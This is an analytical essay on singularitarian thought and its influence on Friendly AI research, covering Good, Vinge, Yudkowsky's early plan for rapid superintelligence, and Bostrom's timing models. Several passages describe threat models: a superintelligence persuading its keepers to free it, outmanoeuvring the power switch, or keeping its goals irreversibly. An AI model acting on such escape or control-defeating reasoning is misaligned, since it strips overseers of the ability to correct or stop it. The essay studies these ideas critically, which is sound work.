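# Singularitarian thought and its influence on the Friendly AI research agenda

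## What the singularity, singularitarianism and Friendly AI mean

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history that would follow the creation of minds smarter than human ones or, in some versions, a runaway acceleration of technology. Singularitarianism was a movement that formed around 2000 among people who thought creating such minds was desirable and worked towards it. Its main author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. He used the name Friendly AI for artificial intelligence that stays reliably beneficial to humans even after it becomes a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. He also used the name for research into how to design such an AI. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that took up this research and was renamed the Machine Intelligence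 Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out the design problem at book length.

The singularity is a prediction, singularitarianism is a goal, and Friendly AI is a design problem. A person can consistently accept one without accepting the others, although the same small group of people took up all three.

For example, someone can expect smarter-than-human machines and dread them. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the word "singularity" its modern meaning, held roughly this view. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that nobody could stop the event if it was possible at all, and that human extinction was one possible outcome. Someone can also have the singularitarian goal without making the prediction. An engineer who works on brain-computer interfaces to make people smarter than any human has ever been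 has that goal, but she need not think that she is likely to succeed, or that success would cause a radical break in history. Friendly AI also doesn't apply to her work, because she isn't building an AI.

Working on the design problem requires even fewer assumptions. A person who thinks superintelligent machines are unlikely, or who would much rather nobody built them, can still want to know how to build one whose behaviour stays good for people. Alignment is the later and broader name for the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It covers systems of any capability, including those that nobody expects to be transformative.

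### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this context is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster change in technology and human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

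Ulam's mention of a singularity is one sentence in a long memoir, and it supports less than its fame suggests. He was describing a conversation, not quoting von Neumann, and his wording leaves open which of them chose the word. The sentence directly follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science altogether, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a mathematical function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, but it is unclear whether Ulam meant anything so exact. When Vinge quoted the passage 35 years later, he noticed the missing reference to machine intelligence and thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind rather than the creation of superhuman intellect.

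Von Neumann came closer to the later idea in a 1949 lecture. He argued that automata below a certain complexity can only produce automata simpler than themselves, but that any automaton above it can produce something more complex than itself, so the process can "become explosive". Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), included the lecture in a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The timeline also includes a 1951 talk in which Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon after they first appeared, and to take control at some stage.

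Most later writers start from an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Since humans designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

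The reasoning is hard to fault for the first successor, but the case for an explosion is weaker. A machine that can design a better machine might need twenty years to do it, or might manage only a slightly better one, whose successor improves by even less. An explosion requires each round of improvement to lead quickly to the next, and that claim about rates of growth can't be established by definition. Good also guessed how near human-level machines are to ultraintelligent ones. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reprints Good's reply that anyone able to build such a machine could fairly probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. This is an early opinion about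 what people now call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on AI risk, points out that later writers usually drop this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The condition is odd because people can rely on the machine's advice about controlling it only if it is already docile. Somebody has to make it docile beforehand, which is more or less the problem that Friendly AI researchers set out to solve.

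Good was aware of at least part of this. In a 1959 passage quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he argued that being ready to switch off the power was no safeguard, because the machine could influence who its operators were and eventually replace them with robots. People would have to keep an eye on its "motivation". He added that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon made the matter worth discussing, because the consequences would be so large. Yet in 1982 he still thought that perhaps people should build the machine first and then ask it about the unsolved problems of ethics.

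By 1998 Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion had changed little, but he no longer thought one was desirable. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he wrote that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should probably be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

Vinge made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding, much as the centre of a black hole does. His complaint was partly professional, since he said that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. *What is the singularity?*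 (Yudkowsky, 2001) quotes another passage from the 1980s, in which Vinge described "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, is much more specific. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came "before 2005 or after 2030". Good had thought it more likely than not to come in the twentieth century.

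Vinge argued that progress would then speed up, though he admitted that he had only analogies to support this. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such trials at still higher speeds would outpace humans in the same way, and would presumably build even faster minds. Vinge expected the change to be faster than every earlier technical revolution, and he imagined researchers protesting afterwards that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

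Vinge also described how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants estimated that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, and that computers at the time might therefore fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If so, Vinge wrote, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up".

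He was pessimistic about control. He thought confinement would fail because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would in time come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. Built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but came away unsure because humans have an evolutionary history of deadly competition. He thought a creature designed from scratch might possibly be more benign, but did not go on to ask how to design one.

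### Three theses under one word

By 2000 the word had several meanings. In the text just mentioned, originally a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky wrote that it had first meant a mathematical function that goes to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a failure of foresight. He said it had come to refer to infinities again as enthusiasts extended curves of processing power and other quantities. One such curve, for world population, reached infinity in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence. The early *Singularitarian FAQ* is typical in mixing meanings, describing the singularity within a few sentences as a doubling of processing power in ever shorter intervals, a turning point in the history of the universe, and something like a horizon.

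In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) separated three theses that people had been mixing together. He gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| Thesis | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date milestones such as the creation of AI | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
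| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one must be at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; once technology can improve intelligence, the loop closes and feeds itself | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

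The core claims fit together well. If technology accelerates, the means of improving intelligence arrive sooner. Improved minds can then work on improving those means further, and a world shaped by such minds would be strange to the people who came before it.

Most of the public knows the version of the singularity based on accelerating change, thanks to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he reaffirmed both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His argument rests on the accelerating trend and doesn't require any particular machine to do anything decisive. This sense also best fits a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in July 2026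 that "we are now in the singularity" and went on to describe one continuing exponential without a single tipping point.

The strong claims contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, and smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. According to the strong event horizon thesis, the forecast is worthless after that arrival, because the forecaster is trying to predict what minds superior to his own will do. According to the strong intelligence explosion thesis, the forecast is wrong because it is much too slow. Moore's law measured how fast human engineers improved chips, and once machines do the engineering, the pace of progress depends on the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, and an advocate of the strong explosion thesis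 would have trouble explaining why the machines would take that long.

Yudkowsky used the Moore's law example to show how accelerating change conflicts with each of its rivals. He did not spell out the remaining conflict, between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The claim that machines will rapidly improve themselves until they become superintelligent is a forecast about the period after they surpass humans, and the strong event horizon thesis rules out all such forecasts.

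The essay did not end the confusion. The science journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview had gone badly because he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The Singularity Institute was not always careful either. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presented "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion and cited both Kurzweil and Vinge for it, the same mixture Yudkowsky had objected to. Yudkowsky eventually advised readers of his website to forget the word, and wrote there that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

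### Friendly AI and the event horizon

The distinction matters for safety because Friendly AI is incompatible with one of the strong claims, the strong event horizon thesis. A designer of Friendly AI wants to be able to predict that a mind much smarter than herself will be good for people. If this thesis were true, she could not predict how the machine would behave after it surpassed her, whatever she built into it, and she would have no reason to expect better results from one design than another. Pessimists would be equally unable to predict a catastrophe.

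So anyone who works on Friendly AI has to reject this thesis, and there are decent grounds for doing so. Yudkowsky illustrated the thesis with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves one could predict only by playing at its level. None of the people who built Deep Blue could play at that level, but they could predict quite confidently that its moves would tend towards winning, because they knew its goal. Friendly AI rests on the hope that the same would hold for a superintelligence with the right goals.

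The analogy has two obvious weak points. Nothing defines what is good for people as exactly as the rules of chess define winning. Deep Blue also did not rewrite itself, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which is built to improve its own design and expected to grow from modest beginnings to superintelligence. Knowing such a machine's goals at the start may be of little use if they change along the way.

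Yudkowsky answered the second worry with a thought experiment. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want anyone killed and can foresee that the pill would lead him to kill. By the same reasoning, a mind advanced enough to modify itself precisely would tend to keep its original goals. The argument covers only minds that understand what a modification will do to them. A system that modifies itself clumsily could lose its goals without choosing to. Yudkowsky presented the argument as a rough one and said that his long-term research programme was to develop a formal theory of such matters. The case against the strong event horizon thesis was therefore that some predictions about smarter minds look possible, but nobody had yet shown that these include the one Friendly AI needs.

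Vinge does not seem to have held the strong thesis consistently. His argument that a confined machine would talk its way out is a prediction about what a superhuman mind would do. He also wrote that people have the freedom "to establish initial conditions", although it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. That position is close to the core claim, which is compatible with Friendly AI because a designer needs to settle only a few aspects of the future beforehand, and the rest can be strange.

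### The single-event assumption

Much of the early thinking about Friendly AI rested on the single-event assumption, which is more specific than the idea of an intelligence explosion. It holds that superintelligence will arrive in a single, sudden event, that the first system to get there will determine the outcome, and that nobody will be able to undo it. These claims are usually grouped together, but each needs its own evidence.

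Suddenness is the oldest part of the idea of the singularity. Vinge thought that all the old rules might be thrown away "in the blink of an eye", and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. The strong intelligence explosion thesis proposes a mechanism for this, in which improvements set off further improvements, as fissions do in a nuclear chain reaction.

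According to Yudkowsky's website, the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself "may" determine the future of intelligence that originates on Earth. Good (1962) had earlier made a related political recommendation, that there should sooner or later be only one of his "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. In 1966 an author named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, predicted that a nation that let a superhuman machine make its decisions would come to dominate the others. Every major nation would then have to do the same or submit, and eventually one central authority would control the whole Earth.

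The first system is distinct from the group that builds it, though the two are easy to confuse. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) rejected the idea that whoever develops the key technology first will control the universe while everyone else scrapes by or dies. He thought the forces involved would be so large that differences between human factions would not matter, but he allowed that he might be wrong. One can agree with him and still hold that the first machine's goals determine everything, for its builders and their rivals alike.

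The claim of irreversibility rests partly on the Gandhi argument that the machine will not want to change its goals. This would matter little if people could change the goals themselves or turn the machine off, so the claim also needs an argument that they could not, such as Good's about the power switch or Vinge's about confinement.

The three claims are separable, since different authors held different combinations of them. Vinge thought the world's computer networks might wake up all at once, which would be sudden but would hardly leave a first system whose goals its designers could have chosen. Cade's nations reach world domination through ordinary rivalry over what could be many years, so the leader wins without a sudden change. Good's 1998 comparison of humanity to lemmings didn't depend on speed or a winner, only on a competition that nobody could leave and an irreversible handover.

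The claims partly support each other. If AI takes a week to go from human level to superintelligence, a project with a one-month lead finishes before its rivals start that transition. If the transition takes ten years, the same lead is worth almost nothing unless the leader can extend it or keep rivals out. A fast takeoff therefore lends some support to the claim about the first system. It lends less support to the irreversibility claim, because a fast change is not necessarily permanent. If all the claims hold, the designers get one attempt and must finish the design before they can observe the system.

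### Believers and activists

The word "Singularitarian" is also ambiguous. Mark Plus, of a circle of technological optimists called the Extropians, coined it in 1991 to mean a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted to use it for something else. In a recollection quoted on the Alignment Forum, he says that Plus had not done much with the word, and that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it.

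In the new definition, from 2000, a Singularitarian is someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technological means and "who works to that end". Yudkowsky put this first in a longer list of principles and stated explicitly that believing a singularity possible, or even probable, was no longer enough. He estimated that people who helped when an opportunity happened to come along met roughly 25 per cent of the requirement, those who looked for opportunities 50 per cent, and those who planned and created them 80 per cent.

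Yudkowsky's definition also excluded anyone who wanted a singularity only for themselves. He imagined a woman who believes that the first person to upload her mind into a computer will take everything and shut out the rest of humanity, and who intends to be that person. He compared her to someone who advocates liberty only for himself and so is not a libertarian. Motives did not otherwise matter, and neither did optimism. Someone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity could still qualify, provided they accepted being exterminated along with everyone else. The definition did not require a Singularitarian to believe that superintelligence would be safe, or to do anything to make it safe.

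The activist sense of "Singularitarian" never fully displaced the older one. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter entitled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", as LessWrong notes in its entry on the word, and he uses the term for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition does not require activism. Yudkowsky conceded in 2000 that the activism of some Singularitarians might also, for the moment, consist of "waiting for something to do", and he hoped that activity would increase with the creation of the Singularity Institute.

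## The case for creating superintelligence as fast as possible, 1996–2001

On 1 January 2000, the date also given on the Principles, Yudkowsky (2000) announced "The Plan to Singularity" on the Extropians' mailing list. It was a book-length plan for Singularitarians who had been waiting for something to do. He wrote that the target date was 2010 if work began soon.

The Extropians were a natural audience. According to the web page *Extropianism*, their outlook was a response to "doomsayers" in the tradition of Thomas Malthus, who had predicted that population growth would end in starvation. They were part of the wider transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky traced his own movement back through "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" to libertarian science fiction, and much of its hostility to regulation comes from those sources.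 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) also used the list to debate Vinge's idea of the singularity for two weeks in September 1998, and Vinge took part.

By then Yudkowsky had been a convert for some years. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing a book by Vinge from the library, reading the passage about the point where extrapolation breaks down, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published his first essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), though by 1998 he thought large parts of it were wrong.

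In the plan, Yudkowsky advertised a separate Singularitarian mailing list for people who wanted to help. The *Singularitarian FAQ* also referred readers with questions to a list named SL4. SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked people by how much technological change they could contemplate calmly.

### The Plan to Singularity

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and added that a war that killed billions would probably count as at least a partial failure.

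Yudkowsky planned to reach superintelligence by building a seed AI. He thought a mind was far too complicated for one project to write on a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work across an industry. Singularitarians would write the core architecture and release it as open-source software, and companies would adopt it as a tool that helps programmers find bugs. Information technology made up half of all capital expenditure in the United States, he wrote, so cheaper programming would be profitable enough for an industry to grow around the tool. Volunteers and firms would keep improving it, and eventually a Singularitarian project would run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers.

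Yudkowsky's main evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and chip design. He considered it the only real attempt anyone had made at an artificial mind, and found it comforting that there was no long history of failure. But one program is weak evidence, and other programmers did not have access to its source code.

He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 on hand to keep the project going for three years. He also listed the social conditions for an easy path, including rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought Singularitarians should oppose or evade the rules, and the open-source project might have to move to Australia or China.

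Much of this was out of date within months. Yudkowsky later added a note to the plan saying that, since the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he no longer expected to need an AI industry or open-source development. A private research team would write the seed AI instead, with the original strategy as a fallback, and the deadline did not depend on these details.

He derived it from what he called "Current Rate No Singularity" dates, the years in which technologies would arrive if nobody did anything unusual. His even-odds date for nanotechnology, the construction of machines and materials molecule by molecule, was 2010 or earlier. He guessed 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer. He wanted superintelligence to exist before nanotechnological weapons did. By his estimates AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought it relatively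 easy to accelerate with extra money and effort. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to accelerate, so he gave up on it as a way to reach superintelligence in time. He set 2010 as the target for AI and preferred 2005.

Yudkowsky chose between actions, at least in principle, by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding the results. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the singularity with 50 per cent, while an alternative lowers these to 20 and 45 per cent. If every other future counts as zero, the alternative is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good, even though it makes the singularity less likely. The case for haste therefore depends on Yudkowsky's particular beliefs about the world, not on the method alone.

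### The nine principles

Many of those beliefs are in the Principles, which Yudkowsky divided into four that define a Singularitarian and five that describe what Singularitarians tend to think.

| Principle | Kind | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | The prospect of a singularity shapes a Singularitarian's ideals, whichever version they expect |
| Activism | Definitional | A Singularitarian works to bring a singularity about |
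| Ultratechnology | Definitional | The singularity is a natural event that people cause by technical means |
| Globalism | Definitional | A Singularitarian wants a singularity for everyone and will share the fate of other people |
| Apotheosis | Descriptive | A singularity may give every human endless life and growth |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | All of humanity faces the same choice, and its best chance is to create superintelligence quickly |
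| Intelligence | Descriptive | Better minds find better arguments, so intelligence ranks above any ideology |
| Independence | Descriptive | Each Singularitarian pursues the singularity as a personal goal and needs nobody's permission |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Singularitarians do not try to stop the development of other technologies, even dangerous ones |

The definitional principles are fairly undemanding. Under the Singularity principle, someone who expects only enormous economic growth qualifies as a Singularitarian just as much as someone who expects the whole planet to become a computer, and Yudkowsky thought both should act in about the same way. He intended the Ultratechnology principle to exclude mystics. A Singularitarian could believe that the singularity would trigger Armageddon, as long as the belief didn't affect the engineering.

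The case for haste is mostly in the principles of Apotheosis, Solidarity and Nonsuppression. Yudkowsky classed all three as descriptive, meaning that a person could reject them and still be a Singularitarian. The principle of Activism required people to work for a singularity without requiring them to hurry.

The surviving copy of the Principles, which includes revisions up to 19 April 2001, still contains the call for speed under Solidarity, but three other passages already reflect Friendly AI. Under Globalism, Yudkowsky wrote that in the Friendly AI version of the singularity, the enormous forces might still respect every individual's choices. Under Apotheosis, he wrote that the "invention of Friendly AI" had made things more complicated. Under Intelligence, he explained why work on Friendly AI should aim for philosophical ability that equals or exceeds a human's, rather than a particular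 brand of altruism. These passages may date from the last months before the April revision, because in October 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians that the Principles needed revising.

### The argument for haste

The argument was that somebody would eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, so people could only choose which came first. Nanotechnology would soon make the superweapon possible, and in the meantime 150,000 people were dying every day. Any serious attempt at delay would drive the work into secrecy. A superintelligence, however, would probably be ethical, so humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating one "as fast as possible".

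Yudkowsky's argument contains only one prediction about the singularity, that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence. He also relied on a forecast about another technology, a judgement about the value of present lives, a theory of how governments and terrorists behave, and a view about ethics. A person can expect a singularity and reject any of those other premises.

Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence is inevitable if humanity survives long enough. Within a thousand years, he wrote, somebody will create an AI or rebuild a human brain whatever safeguards are in place, and in a million years even evolution would produce superintelligence. He also appealed to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. If a species could carry on forever with minds like ours, an earlier one should have filled the universe by now. But he admitted that he could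 think of no outcome, good or bad, that was consistent with this absence, so the paradox only weakly supports his claim. The argument also gives no reason to build superintelligence within ten years, even if it is certain to exist within a thousand.

**Nanotechnology sets a deadline.** Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop military nanotechnology at full speed and use it at once for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that the new weapons would lack them. He predicted that the world would end this way if nobody intervened, but admitted that he found it difficult to picture the stages of the descent or even his own reaction. The year 2010 passed without such weapons and without a seed AI. The argument could still be made about another superweapon, such as an engineered disease, but it would need a new deadline.

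Winning the race would also achieve nothing unless the winner could stop everyone else's weapons, so Yudkowsky defined success as a mind with "enough power to prevent catastrophe". He therefore assumed that the first superintelligence could settle the outcome for everyone, which is part of the single-event assumption.

The most durable part of the case is that people are dying now. Yudkowsky felt this personally, as all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to live until the singularity. If superintelligence would end death from disease and old age, about 55 million people die for each year it is delayed. But if a year of further preparation lowered the chance of the machine killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save 60 million of the six billion people alive in 2000, in expectation. That is slightly more than would die during the delay, even without counting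 future generations. The daily deaths are therefore a reason to hurry only if a year of preparation lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point.

Yudkowsky thought that delay achieved nothing, because humanity would face the same options later. In the *Singularitarian FAQ*, its editor, Gordon Worley, rated the chances of disaster as high at the time of writing but expected them to fall within a few years as research on Friendly AI progressed. He argued that this was no reason for delay, because the same research brings the singularity closer and makes it safer. This would hold if progress on safety were a by-product of progress on AI. But if the two can advance at different speeds, slowing AI to let safety catch up could be worth many lives.

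Yudkowsky wrote that the coercion needed for a significant delay would tend to ensure that rogue states or terrorists developed the key technologies in secret. This is a reasonable worry about a ban that only some countries enforce, but a weaker objection to a developer choosing to spend another year on its own design, since that involves no coercion.

**A superintelligence would probably be good.** In 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that "the Powers", a term he used for superintelligences, would be ethical. By the 2001 revision he wrote that superintelligent "probably" did mean super-ethical, but that nobody knew whether this included anything like kindness. He gave his reasoning under the principle of Intelligence. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about morality, and anyone who makes one today admits that nearly everyone in the past would have got the matter wrong.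 People today are presumably missing equally important arguments, which a greater mind would find.

At most this shows that a superintelligence would know more about what is right, and it might still not care. Yet the case for haste depends heavily on the premise that it would care, which Yudkowsky soon abandoned. He had preferred superintelligence to a superweapon because intelligence "can have conscience" and people could rely on it not to be blindly destructive. Without that assurance, a superintelligence might itself be the superweapon, and there would be no reason to want it first.

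### Why not ban the rival technology?

Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would lead to a "planetwide and very short war", but he still opposed banning or regulating it and gave four reasons under Nonsuppression.

The pragmatic argument is the same as the secrecy argument. If Western democracies stopped working on nanotechnology, he argued, rogue states would develop it first, just as refusing to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War might have let Hitler win. He did favour measures against the *spread* of dangerous technologies once they existed, such as nuclear weapons.

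Another reason is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each gain by attacking the other but both end up worse off if both attack. He supposed that for every transhumanist who loves AI and thinks nanotechnology will destroy the world, there is one who thinks the reverse. If each tries to suppress the other's technology, they will exhaust themselves and leave the future to people with less foresight, so both do better by leaving each other alone. The argument works well among people who think the other side's technology is merely risky, but someone who is certain that it would be fatal gains little from a truce unless trying to suppress it would have failed anyway.

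He also worried that fear would spread, and that a legislator who learned enough to regulate nanotechnology would want to regulate AI next. His ethical reason was that people are too ignorant and corruptible to decide which lines of research the world can do without. For all he knew, AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

As an exception to the principle, Singularitarians were free to directly oppose a project that deliberately moved against their own technology. Yudkowsky compared this to the anarchocapitalist rule against starting a fight, which permits fighting back.

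### Accepting a singularity that ends humanity

In his early writings, Yudkowsky discussed human extinction with startling calm. In 1998 he was no longer sure that ethical superintelligences would keep people alive, since simple efficiency might require them to take humans apart for their atoms. He wrote that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, his loved ones and the whole human race, and that his dedication would hardly change whether the probability of this was 0 or 90 per cent.

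He argued that life either has some objective meaning or doesn't. If it does, a superintelligence will discover that meaning and act on it. If doing so requires the end of humanity, humans would agree if they understood the matter as well as the superintelligence did. If life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so this possibility can't count against building the machine. Yudkowsky (1998) made the second half of the argument explicit in *Singularity Analysis*. He thought it moderately probable that a superintelligence would conclude that all goals have zero value and stop, but he ignored this case when deciding what to do because it "cancels out" of the calculation.

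He also gave reasons that don't depend on the dilemma: every earlier generation had died, humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and some generation would have to face the choice. Dying while creating something better also seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. In the Principles he called this possible outcome the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and suggested that all of humanity might share it as a goal, though he much preferred the version in which everyone lives.

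The dilemma leaves out the possibility that people can rationally care about things whether or not an objective morality exists. If they can, a machine that killed everyone would destroy something of value without finding a higher purpose, and the probability of extinction would matter a great deal. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had conceded part of this. He wrote under Apotheosis that if no truly objective morality exists, he would choose endless life and growth for humans as his meaning. He now had a preference even if there was no objective morality, so that case no longer cancelled out.

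### Later versions of the case

Few people still defend the whole argument, but parts of it have lasted. Effective accelerationism, a movement that formed on social media in 2022, is the closest in spirit. Its supporters want AI to develop faster, distrust regulators and expect markets and competition to produce good results. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sympathises with them, argued in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. This is a harsher version of the argument from daily deaths, and it too depends on how much risk the extra speed adds.

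David Wood, a British futurist who has "singularitarian" on his business card, rejects the idea that superintelligence brings "superethics". He gives four reasons in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. Intelligent humans are often not ethical. A machine's ethics might permit it to remove people as builders remove ants. The system that people build may be a flawed version of the one they intended. Its makers might deliberately prevent it from overruling harmful instructions. Wood does agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human, could arrive within a few decades and transform human life. He also thinks that the first company or military power to have it might dominate all the others.

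Wood keeps most of the early argument's predictions but concludes that people must deal with the danger before AGI exists, which shows how much that argument depended on confidence in the machine's goodness. He also uses "singularitarian" for a set of views, which is closer to the word's 1991 meaning than to Yudkowsky's.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful modern argument for speed, without assuming that superintelligence will be good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how much risk of extinction people now alive should accept for the chance of much longer lives. He is replying to critics including Yudkowsky, who now wants a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Doing without superintelligence isn't safe either, since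 about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

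Bostrom notes that one can also read the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On this reading, choosing by average life expectancy would also justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years each. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such a choice.

A more realistic model includes the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Expected lifespan is then highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

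(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

and then launch. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is about 19 per cent. A project that starts with a risk of 20 per cent should wait about eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent should wait about nine years. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 69 per cent, and with no progress at all it returns to 97. The early singularitarians were close to this last case, since they thought that delay would buy nothing.

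The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so a population can have an average of 40 years left to live and still lose few people in the next year. With the actual death rate and the same 10 per cent progress, waiting is worthwhile at any present risk above about 6 per cent, rather than 19 per cent.

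Bostrom tests many refinements. Discounting future years favours a later launch in the basic model, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. A better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier date, as does giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. In most of these variations, the best delay is at most a few years.

He also thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers can learn more about safety once they have the actual system to study than beforehand, so a few months at that stage may be worth more than years earlier on. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until AGI is possible, then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. The advice to move quickly is sound only if someone really will pause at the end, a difficulty Bostrom recognizes.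 He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that any lead at present is a matter of months and that it is unclear who is ahead.

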